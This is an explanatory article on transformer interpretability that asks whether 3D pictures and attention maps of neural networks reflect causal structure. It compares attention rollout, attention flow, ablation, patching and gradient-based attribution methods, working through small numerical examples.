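# Do 3D pictures of a neural network show its real causal structure? Attention flow and attribution compared

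## What 3D pictures of a network draw, and what would make them faithful

A language model such as ChatGPT is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. It holds far too many numbers for anyone to read through, so people draw it, often as a 3D graph that viewers can rotate, with dots for parts of the network and lines for the connections between them. One animation of an "AI brain", posted on X on 3 June 2026, had about 845,000 views by the next day. There seems to be no public information about who made it, which model it shows, if any, or what its lines represent, so viewers can't tell whether it depicts a real computation.

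A 3D picture can look like the inside of a neural network without showing its structure. Santiago Ortiz repeatedly gave ChatGPT the prompt "Intelligence is" and drew the statistical paths through its replies as a 3D network. FlowingData's *Visualizing the statistical connections behind ChatGPT* (2024) remarks that the result resembles a computer's brain if you squint. But the lines are paths through text that ChatGPT produced, so Ortiz could draw them without access to the model's internal values, and nobody could work out the model's layers from them.

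What a reader can learn from a picture about causes inside a model therefore depends on what its lines represent. To sort the pictures this way, the reader needs to know a few of the model parts they show.

### The machinery behind the lines

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain step by step in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of the pictures below use, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 96 or more in some larger models.

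Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every component in a layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every component's output, so it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed to the result.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. An MLP, or feedforward layer in the textbook's vocabulary, processes one token position at a time and takes nothing from the others. An attention head carries information from one position to another, and heads supply most of the lines that pictures draw between words. For the token at position i, a head computes:

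- a score for each position j up to and including i: score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
- an attention weight for each of those positions: αᵢⱼ = softmax of the scores over j
- a weighted sum: headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here q, k and v (the query, key and value) are three vectors that the head derives from the residual stream, and d is the number of entries in the query. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so the attention weight αᵢⱼ is the share that position i gives position j when the head gathers information. Another matrix converts the weighted sum of values into a vector that is added to the residual stream. Researchers call the query and key side of a head QK, which determines where the head takes information from, and the value and output side OV, which determines what it copies from there.

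An attention map is a picture whose lines or colours stand for attention weights. Jurafsky and Martin print one for the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", with dark shading from "it" to "chicken" and "road". They describe the drawing as schematic.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. If one token's logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, its odds against any other token are multiplied by about 2.7.

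### Four things a line can stand for

In the simplest pictures, lines represent the network's architecture. *Brendan Bycroft's Home Page & Projects* describes LLM Visualization, a 3D web page that first shows a tiny network that sorts short lists of the letters A, B and C. The page draws this network with its working weights, so the numbers on screen come from a real computation. The same renderer can also draw a network the size of GPT-2 Small, but without the weights, because that file is hundreds of megabytes. In this second drawing, a line means only that the design allows numbers to pass from one part to another, so the picture would look the same for every prompt, and even for an untrained network. The drawing is accurate and helps readers grasp the relative sizes of the parts, but it can't show which connections matter for a given answer, because the residual stream lets nearly every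 component influence nearly every later one.

Other pictures do show numbers, but the numbers are made up. luma.gl's *Inside a Transformer*, a demonstration built on a browser graphics library, takes the viewer through ten stages with an animated network, signal pulses, an attention map and bars for the next-token probabilities. The developers wrote formulas to generate all of it, and they openly describe the weights and probabilities as "deliberately illustrative". That seems fine for teaching, but someone who sees a ten-second clip without the accompanying text can't tell that the numbers are invented.

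A single program can show either real or invented data. Calkin's *LLM Circuits Visualizer* offers a 3D view of neurons for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they compute. The scene shows data from a model if the user supplies an access key, and mock activations otherwise. In either case, the user can rotate the scene, click on a neuron and highlight its connections to others. Calkin also warns that real activations may require special access to the model, so even a user with a key needs to check whether the activations are real.

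A third group of makers run a real model on a prompt, save its internal numbers and draw them. A forward pass is one run from the prompt to the scores for the next token. AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026) covers a tool from March 2026 that shows, in 3D and 2D, the activations and attention scores from a forward pass of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Parhar's *GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* plots the same model's attention weights in 3D. Each layer's heads are stacked along one axis, token pairs are spread along the other two, and hovering over a point shows its exact weight. Cho, Kim and colleagues' *Transformer Explainer* runs a live GPT-2 in the reader's browser, so that non-experts can try their own sentences.

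The most detailed example is mm, a tool from the makers of the machine-learning library PyTorch. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) uses it to show one head in the middle of GPT-2 Small (layer 5, head 4), with real weights and with activations from a single 256-token passage. The attention grid has a strong diagonal, which means that each token takes most of its information from itself and its near predecessors. The far-left column is also filled, because every token gives at least some weight to the first token. A head in the first layer instead spreads its attention almost evenly. *Inside the Matrix* cautions that patterns from one input may not hold for others, and that the attention grid should not be viewed in isolation because "V is an equal player". V is the table of value vectors that the attention weights multiply.

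Neuropulse's *A real transformer, laid bare* makes a stronger claim, that every line and every brightness in its picture is a direct readout from a forward pass of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The positions of the dots come from a statistical summary of the model's weights, so proximity on the screen doesn't measure any signal. Unusually, Neuropulse includes a test suite, which compares the browser version with a reference copy of Phi-3-mini on all 3,072 numbers of the residual stream at nine layers, the attention computation in the last layer, and the output probabilities on 15 prompts. The developer tells users to expect the same top token every time, with small differences in the numbers because the browser version stores its weights in compressed form. This is about as good as documentation of a 3D picture gets, but the tests only check that the numbers on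 screen match the numbers in the model.

Finally, a line can stand for a score that somebody calculated afterwards. No such number occurs in the forward pass; the maker derives it from numbers that do. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, do this for a flat picture, a Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band shows how much of some quantity flows along it. Their method starts from the prediction at the top and works downwards. At each layer it compares the length of the vector that attention added with the length of the vector that was already in the stream:

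attention's share = ‖added by attention‖ / (‖added by attention‖ + ‖already in the stream‖)

If attention adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 4, attention receives a fifth of the flow, and the other four fifths continue down the same token position. The method then divides attention's fifth among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, averaged over all the heads in the layer. It calculates the MLP's share by the same comparison of lengths, then repeats the procedure one layer down.

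These bands are built from real values, but how to combine them is a choice. Brunello and colleagues offer a second method, which weights each part by how closely its decoded tokens match the result. A long vector can leave the answer's logit unchanged if its direction is unrelated to the answer, and weighting by length misses this. Averaging over heads also loses information, because a head with a large effect counts as much as one with none.

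Attribution graphs are also calculated scores. Their edges come from a more readable stand-in for the model. The graphs can take a long time to compute. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the graph for one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a data-centre processor.

### When a line makes a causal claim

Some researchers call the edges in their graphs causal. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), a paper about models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, defines a graph with one node for each token position at each layer. An edge means that the state at one node contributes to the state at another, and its weight "measures the strength of this causal contribution". This definition alone doesn't determine the weight, because a contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and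 someone has to specify the alternative.

The most useful way to make a 3D picture of a network faithful is to define its edges by experiment. A causal claim about an edge is a prediction of what changes when someone intervenes on it. For example, the claim that the connection from part u to part v is worth 0.4 to the answer "Paris" might mean that if the signal v receives from u is replaced with zeros and everything else is left as it was, the logit of "Paris" will fall by 0.4. Anyone who can run the model can test this. A complete claim has to specify the replacement signal, which parts stay frozen while others react, and which output counts. Two researchers who choose these differently may get different strengths for the same edge without either having made a mistake.

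Two kinds of intervention are common. Ablation removes part of the model or overwrites its output, for instance with zeros or with its average over many texts. Patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. To test whether a head carries the identity of the country in "The capital of France is", a researcher can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save that head's output, and insert it into the run about France. If the logit of "Rome" goes up and that of "Paris" goes down, the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two countries. Ablating the head would be a less specific test, because it would measure everything the prediction loses without the head, including effects unrelated to countries.

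*LLM-MRI*, an interactive page about GPT-2, combines pictures of attention with a causal test. It shows attention heatmaps for all 12 heads in each of the 12 layers and lets users ablate heads. A user can find a striking pattern, remove the head that produced it, and see what happens to the prediction.

InTraVisTo also has an intervention, and Brunello and colleagues report one case in detail. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write the digits of 13843234 in reverse. The right answer is 43234831, but the model swapped the 8 and the 3 and wrote 43234381. When they translated the internal vectors at the point of the error into their closest tokens, they found an 8 in the output of an MLP near the top of the network, although the model then wrote a 3. Their flow diagram gave that MLP 1.7 percent of the flow, against at least 1.8 percent for the other parts at the same layer.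 They conjectured that the model had found the right digit but failed to carry it through to the output. To test this, they overwrote the hidden state with the vector for "8". The model then wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. The researchers attributed the extra 3 to the inserted vector, which the network had not produced itself and which may have disturbed later tokens.

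This result confirms that the hidden state at that position affects which digit the model outputs, which few people would have doubted. It is much weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because writing a strong "8" into the upper part of a network will probably produce an 8 whatever caused the original error. A closer test would have amplified only the suspect MLP's output, to see whether that was enough to restore the digit. A gap between 1.7 and 1.8 percent on one prompt is also thin evidence that the MLP was unusually weak.

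Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. The shading from "it" to "chicken" and "road" is highly plausible. Jurafsky and Martin call it "a sensible result", since "it" could refer to either word at that point in the sentence, and most readers would agree. But they would be judging from their knowledge of English. A head could have the same attention weights, and so produce the same sensible shading, yet copy nothing from either word that affects the prediction. Testing whether the shading is faithful would require ablating what the head copies.

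Such doubts about attention maps are now common. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of how transformers fail, recounts how these maps became a standard way to explain model behaviour and concludes that raw attention is unreliable as "a faithful causal explanation for decision-making". The Neuropulse page also uses the word "faithful", but its test for "a faithful rendering" is whether the top tokens match. The rendering may well pass that test and be faithful to the model's values, but a drawing can show every value correctly and still give the wrong impression of which ones mattered.

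### Two tokens and one head

A small invented example illustrates the gap. One head, at the last position of a prompt, reads two tokens, giving A an attention weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. For simplicity, the example has no later layers between the head's output and the logits. If the head gave a token its full attention, the content copied from it would add 0.1 to the answer's logit for A, or 4 for B.

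The head's output is a weighted sum, so each token's contribution is its attention weight times the effect of its content:

| Token | Attention weight | Effect on the logit at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 |

In an attention map of this head, the line to A is nine times as thick as the line to B, but A has the smaller effect on the answer. With the attention weights fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, ablating what the head copies from A lowers the answer's logit by 0.09, while ablating what it copies from B lowers it by 0.40. If the logits of the other tokens don't change, the first ablation reduces the answer's odds against any other token by about 9 percent, and the second by about a third.

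A picture of true, recorded values can still mislead about causes. That map correctly shows the 0.9 and 0.1 that the head computed, and a test suite like the one in Neuropulse would pass it, but it shows just one of two numbers that matter only as a product. This is the point of PyTorch's warning about V. In the GPT-2 head that mm displays, every token gives some weight to the first token of the passage, and the input vector at that first position has atypical values in almost every entry. The weights alone can't show whether the filled column on the left of the grid stands for a large contribution to the head's output or hardly any.

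The toy case also shows why a causal claim needs to state its baseline. Suppose B's content on another prompt would add 3 at full weight instead of 4. Patching in that content lowers the answer's logit by 0.1 × (4 − 3) = 0.10, hardly more than ablating A did, whereas ablating B lowered it by 0.40. Both figures for B are correct, but ablation compares B's content with nothing, while patching compares it with a fairly similar alternative.

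To make this drawing faithful to causes, its maker would have to set the widths to 0.09 and 0.40 and tell the viewer that they predict the effect of ablating what the head copies from a token while the attention weights stay fixed. The prediction is exact here only because the example is so simple. In a real model, later layers respond to the ablation, and the attention weights depend on the contents of the tokens.

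## The case for attention as a map of information flow

The two-token head makes attention maps look worse than they are, because attention is the only way for information to pass from one token position to another in a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) starts with a transformer that has no layers and can predict the next token only from the current one. Such a model could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing earlier in the sentence could affect its prediction. Adding MLPs wouldn't change this, because an MLP processes each position separately. So if "France" affects what a model writes after "The capital of France is", the information must have passed through attention weights somewhere.

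The model also multiplies value vectors by the attention weights, so a weight of 0.9 is a number used in the computation, whereas an attribution score depends on a rule that a researcher chose. An attention map therefore shows exactly where each head takes information from, though not what it copies.

Reading attention weights takes almost no extra computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) points out that the model already produces them as it generates text. Ablation requires another run for every change, so testing each token of a 1,000-token prompt separately would take 1,000 runs.

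### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, a line from "it" to "road" connects two words. In higher layers, it connects two positions in the residual stream, each of which already contains information from other words.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer Google model that reads a whole sentence at once. They calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input token, then converted these sensitivities into shares of the total. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12. In the last two layers, 30 percent of positions were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

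The original words can still mostly be recovered, though. With a learned linear transformation, Brunner and colleagues could match 93 percent of the last layer's vectors to the right input token. A label such as "road" on an upper node therefore usually identifies the word that started there, but it can mislead a viewer about what the node now holds. For example, in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended to the word "a" partly because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position.

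### Rollout and flow, step by step

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention weights back to the input words. Both start by averaging the weights over the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix W per layer. Row i of W lists the share of its attention that position i gives to each position.

Both algorithms then allow for the residual stream, which keeps a position's old content alongside whatever attention adds. To represent this, Abnar and Zuidema mix each matrix half and half with the identity matrix I, in which every position gives all its weight to itself:

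A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

In an example with two tokens and two layers, the first token can attend only to itself, so its weights are (1, 0) in both layers. If the second token's raw weights on tokens 1 and 2 are (0.8, 0.2) in layer 1 and (0.4, 0.6) in layer 2, mixing turns them into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8).

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a position's content that comes from a position one layer down. It multiplies the weights along each path from the top to an input token and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices of all the layers. For the second position after layer 2:

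- share from token 1: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52
- share from token 2: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Layer 2 gives more attention weight to token 2 than to token 1, but rollout scores token 1 slightly higher. This is because much of the information at the second position after layer 1 came from token 1.

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Because different paths can share a pipe, the sum of their limits could exceed that pipe's capacity, so a maximum-flow algorithm computes the most that can get through in total. From the top of the second position down to token 1, one route has pipes of 0.2 and 1 and carries 0.2, and the other has pipes of 0.8 and 0.4 and carries 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The only open route to token 2 has pipes of 0.8 and 0.6, so it also carries 0.6.

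Rollout's 0.52 is a share. If every position were just a blend of the positions below it in these proportions, 52 percent of the final blend would come from token 1. Flow's 0.6 is the most that could travel between token 1 and the top if no other token were using the connections. The two maximums add up to 1.2, so they can't be shares of one whole. Flow is also slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

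Multiplying attention matrices has a sound basis. Elhage and colleagues show that when one head copies what an earlier head wrote, the pair acts like a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. But the virtual head also has an OV matrix, the product of the two heads' OV matrices, and rollout leaves it out. Rollout also averages the heads before multiplying, so its result doesn't show which pairs of heads work together.

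In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) tried to justify attention flow by connecting it to Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that the flows of tokens in the same layer are Shapley values when the payoff is the total flow, and that raw attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values.

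Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found a gap in the proof, which assumes that tokens in the same layer never compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. The tokens in the two-token example do compete, because both depend on the pipe of 0.8. The most that can flow to both at once is therefore 1, which can split as 0.6 and 0.4 or the other way round, and nothing in the algorithm favours either split. Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing each token's flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. As they acknowledge, this makes the Shapley result trivial. The payoff is still an amount of attention, so even a correct proof wouldn't show how much each token affected the model's answer.

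### What both algorithms ignore

Both algorithms leave out the value vectors, as a single head's attention map does. Suppose in the two-token example the content from token 1 raises the answer's logit by 2 and that from token 2 lowers it by 2. Rollout still gives 0.52 and 0.48, and flow still gives 0.6 to each. Attention weights are never negative, so a map of them can't show whether a token raises or lowers the answer's logit.

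A rollout map is also the same for every possible answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout reflects how an image classifier routes information more closely than gradient-based methods, which measure sensitivity to small changes. But it accepts that a rollout map doesn't depend on which class the model favours. Likewise, rollout on a language model can't show why it preferred "Paris" to "Rome".

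Some of the attention in a map may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has appreciably more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output. When they removed the part of the weights that has no effect, a prominent peak of attention on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappeared. Abnar and Zuidema suggested that future work could build their graphs from these corrected weights.

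Both algorithms also leave out MLPs, so neither accounts for how an MLP can amplify or erase the information a head has just brought in.

The half-and-half rule is a guess. Rollout always gives attention half the weight, whereas the length-based method of Brunello and colleagues varies the share with how much attention adds. The error can build up over many layers, especially in models like GPT-2, where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. In the two-token example, whatever reaches the first position stays there. If the second token kept a mixed weight of 0.8 on itself through 12 layers, rollout would trace only 0.8¹², or about 7 percent, of its final content to itself and the other 93 percent to token 1.

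Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias towards early tokens, and they analysed only models in which each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. Metzger and colleagues later adapted flow to GPT-style models. They divide each flow value by a factor that depends on the tokens' positions, chosen so that a network with equal weights everywhere would give every token the same flow.

Depth also causes trouble when every input can attend to every other, because the rows of the rollout matrix can converge until every position appears to draw on the inputs in the same proportions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found that this convergence grew stronger with depth in transformers that predict people's ages from metabolic measurements. They warn that convergence alone isn't evidence that a model has learned anything, and they use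 rollout only to describe how attention spreads.

### The tests of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with 6 layers of 8 heads, to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to match "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model was right 96 percent of the time.

To find out which words mattered, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this effect with the ranking by attention from the position that fed the classifier. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are the averages over 2,000 sentences:

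| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both algorithms did far better than raw attention. The gap was smaller when Abnar and Zuidema used gradients as the benchmark, with rollout scoring 0.54 and flow 0.61, compared with 0.46 for raw attention.

Both algorithms did worse than raw attention in layer 1 (the first column). Raw attention's correlation there was 0.69, close to the highest in the table. Rollout and flow differ from raw attention in that layer only by the half-and-half mix, so the mix alone cut the correlation by more than half.

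On a second task, in which DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified sentences as positive or negative, every method correlated only weakly with gradients. Over 100 sentences, the last layer's correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation was about 0.2, so the differences between methods were much smaller than the variation between sentences.

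Abnar and Zuidema also hid a pronoun in two sentences and had BERT predict it. For "The author talked to Sara about [hidden] book", rollout and flow both pointed to the person who matched the pronoun BERT rated more likely. For "Mary convinced John of [hidden] love", only flow pointed to the matching person. Together, the tests give decent evidence that on the verb task, tracing attention back to the input finds influential words better than reading the last layer's attention. They are weak evidence about other tasks, and they didn't cover the lines between intermediate positions.

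### Attention maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions, but attention maps are still widely used. Many follow the style of BertViz, an open-source tool from the same year. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes its main view, which joins words with lines whose thickness shows the attention weight and whose colour shows the head. The larger version of BERT has 384 heads, so a second view shows heads as thumbnails. Vig found a GPT-2 head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor", and he suggested it might be a source of gender bias. The map was a good way to find one suspicious head among 144, but Vig didn't ablate the head to see whether the bias went away.

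Later tools cover more text and more heads. *AttentionViz* (2023) places queries and keys in one picture so that users can look for general trends in what a head does. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads across 37 models. Users can search these pages for induction heads, for example, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

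Some of these maps are less complete for newer architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. *MoEXViz* (2026) praises BertViz and similar tools for their pictures of attention but notes that none can show this routing.

Some tools add up attention across layers without tracing it back. *Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, November 2025) presents a tool for GPT-2 that draws each word's path through the layers and scales the size of earlier words by their influence. It calculates influence by averaging the attention weights over heads and summing them over layers. In the two-token example, the raw weights would give token 1 a score of 1.2 and token 2 a score of 0.8. Rollout gives token 1 only a narrow lead, and flow gives a tie. Singh and Mueller call their scores heuristic and say the scores may not reflect causes.

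They also report that the same earlier word can take a different path depending on which later word the user selects, and they attribute this to GPT-2 recomputing its vectors at every step. But if the preceding text is the same, recomputing gives the same vectors, because a position in GPT-2 takes no information from later positions. The difference more likely comes from t-SNE, which flattens the vectors into two dimensions and can place the same vector differently from one run to the next.

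Rollout remains popular for image models. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses it when fine-tuning these models towards human patterns of attention, because last-layer attention doesn't account for the mixing in earlier layers. Students also still learn both algorithms. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, recommend rollout for quick exploration and ablation for checking the result.

Researchers have also mapped attention between whole sentences instead of words. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They averaged attention between sentences and found "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that make a plan or reconsider a step. To measure how much a sentence mattered, they had the model rewrite its reasoning 100 times from that point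 on. The sentences that receiver heads attended to most tended to have more effect on later ones, but the rank correlation was only 0.22.

The best recent evidence for attention comes from treating heads unequally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head gave high weights to the three distances in the model's answer, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated words. Rollout and *Semantic Pathway* would average the useful head with all the others.

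The method AT2 gives each attention head its own coefficient. It learns the coefficients by ablating random parts of many training texts and finding the combination of attention weights that best predicts the effects. It can then score a new text from its attention weights alone. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for every text, even where simple averages of attention were quite inaccurate. Attention weights can therefore predict a good deal about which words influence an answer, but AT2 needed ablations to learn how much each head should count.

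## The case for attribution: scoring each connection by its contribution

AT2 had to learn from ablations how much each attention head matters. Attribution methods instead calculate contributions from the model's own arithmetic, for one prompt and one answer at a time. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that most people who offer attention as an explanation should use these methods. They observe that researchers who do this usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, which is what attribution methods are designed to measure. The explanation is usually meant for the model's developer, who needs it to be faithful more than plausible.

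Attribution methods typically cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step of it. Researchers often tested attention maps by comparing them with gradients, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and Bastings and Filippova wonder why they didn't just use the gradients. Computing gradients takes only one extra pass, backwards through the network, so saving computation is a weak reason to use attention instead.

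The argument is convincing for ranking input words. It doesn't apply to the question of what a particular head does, and Bastings and Filippova agree that the role of attention is worth studying. They also concede that a list of word scores explains a prediction only in a narrow sense, since it leaves out everything the model computes between the words and the answer. To fill that gap, researchers have applied the same calculations to connections inside the model.

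### Scoring the input words

A gradient is a slope: it measures how much the output changes, per unit, when some number in the model changes very slightly. One backward pass gives the slope for every number at once. The simplest attribution method, gradient times input, multiplies each token's vector by its slope:

- score of token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the token's input vector and f is the output, such as the answer's logit. The slope measures how sensitive the output is to the token, and multiplying the slope by the vector estimates how much the token contributed.

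When the attention weights of the two-token head are fixed, the slope of the logit is 0.9 for A's content and 0.1 for B's, so the slopes reproduce the attention map. Multiplying each slope by the token's content (0.1 for A and 4 for B) gives 0.09 and 0.40, which are the effects of the two ablations.

The match is exact because a head with fixed weights only multiplies and adds. Other parts of a network can be nonlinear, so the slope at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 2 × 0 = 0, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

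Their own method, integrated gradients, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value and averages the slope along the way:

- score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x

Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true change in the output. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

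In practice, a program measures the slope at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300. Five evenly spaced points would be too few for the example, because only two of them (0.4 and 0.8) fall on the rising part, and the score would be 0.8.

Completeness fixes the total credit but leaves open how to divide it. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input half. Ablation would score both at 1, because setting either input to 0 removes the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer integrated gradients to Shapley values here. They argued that a straight line was the natural choice of path, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*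 (2023) that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness.

The baseline is also a choice. A black image is a natural baseline for pictures, but text has no obvious equivalent. Bau Lab lists zero vectors, padding tokens, average vectors and unrelated text, and warns that switching between them can change the scores dramatically. The points between a baseline and a real word may also match no word, so the method can depend on how the model treats inputs that no text could produce.

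### Passing the score back layer by layer

Relevance propagation starts at the output and works down. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. The output's score is the first relevance, and each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

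- relevance that neuron k passes to input i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the neuron's relevance, aᵢ is the input's activation and wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs supplied 6 and −2. The inputs then receive 3 and −1, which still add up to 2. If every neuron follows this rule, the relevance in each layer adds up to the output's score. Unlike attention rollout, the method explains a single answer, and it can give negative scores to words that counted against that answer. It also assigns an amount to every connection, so it produces the edges of a graph as well as scores for the inputs.

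But many ways of dividing the score keep the total constant. Bach and colleagues define relevance propagation as a set of constraints and say that different algorithms can satisfy them. The choice is harder in transformers because a head multiplies the attention weight by the value vector, and both depend on the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. The older rule treats attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the content. In the two-token head, A's content would receive 0.09 and B's 0.40. A newer variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. The contents would then receive 0.045 and 0.20, and the same amounts would go to the attention weights and on towards the queries and keys.

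The same forward pass through one head can therefore give two different graphs. The second has the advantage of giving some credit to whatever determined where the head attended, but its equal split is a convention, much like the half-and-half rule in rollout.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. This is a serious flaw in a method meant to explain only how outputs depend on inputs, but it would be less troubling for a picture of a network's inner structure, since two such networks may compute their answers differently.

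The calculation takes little more compute than a gradient. Arras and colleagues show that a program can run it in a single backward pass, as gradient times input with altered slopes.

### From words to connections

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score connections without tracing anything back from a logit. The nodes of their graph are the states of the residual stream at each token position, after each attention block and each MLP. Every node is a sum of vectors that arrive from below. One is the old content of the stream. The others are an MLP's output or, in an attention block, what each head copies from each position, multiplied by the attention weight. An edge's importance depends on how close its vector z is to the sum y:

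- proximity(z, y) = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or 0 if this is negative
- importance of z = its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors that arrive at y

The length ‖ ‖ here is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the vectors (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) arrive at a node, their sum is (3, 1), which has length 4. Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are two thirds, one third and zero.

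The algorithm starts from the final state at the last position and keeps every incoming edge whose importance is above a threshold, such as 0.04. It then moves to the nodes at the other ends of those edges and repeats the process until it reaches the input words.

These scores correct the main fault of an attention map, because they include the content as well as the weight. But they compare each vector only with the sum. In the example, (−1, 0) cancels a quarter of the first vector and still scores zero, so a head that erases information could disappear from the graph. The scores also don't depend on the answer, so the routes for a prompt are the same whether someone wants to explain "Paris" or "Rome", as with rollout.

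Ferrando and Voita tested the method on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John hands somebody a drink, and GPT-2 Small should supply the name "Mary". The routes consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers had linked to this task by patching, plus several that appeared for almost every prompt. The extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names, which suggests that those heads aren't specific to this task. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, reports that the method needs no carefully matched prompts but tends to find more generic components and larger circuits.

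It is also fast. For 50 prompts, the routes took 5 seconds, while ACDC, an automated search that patches edges, took 8 minutes.

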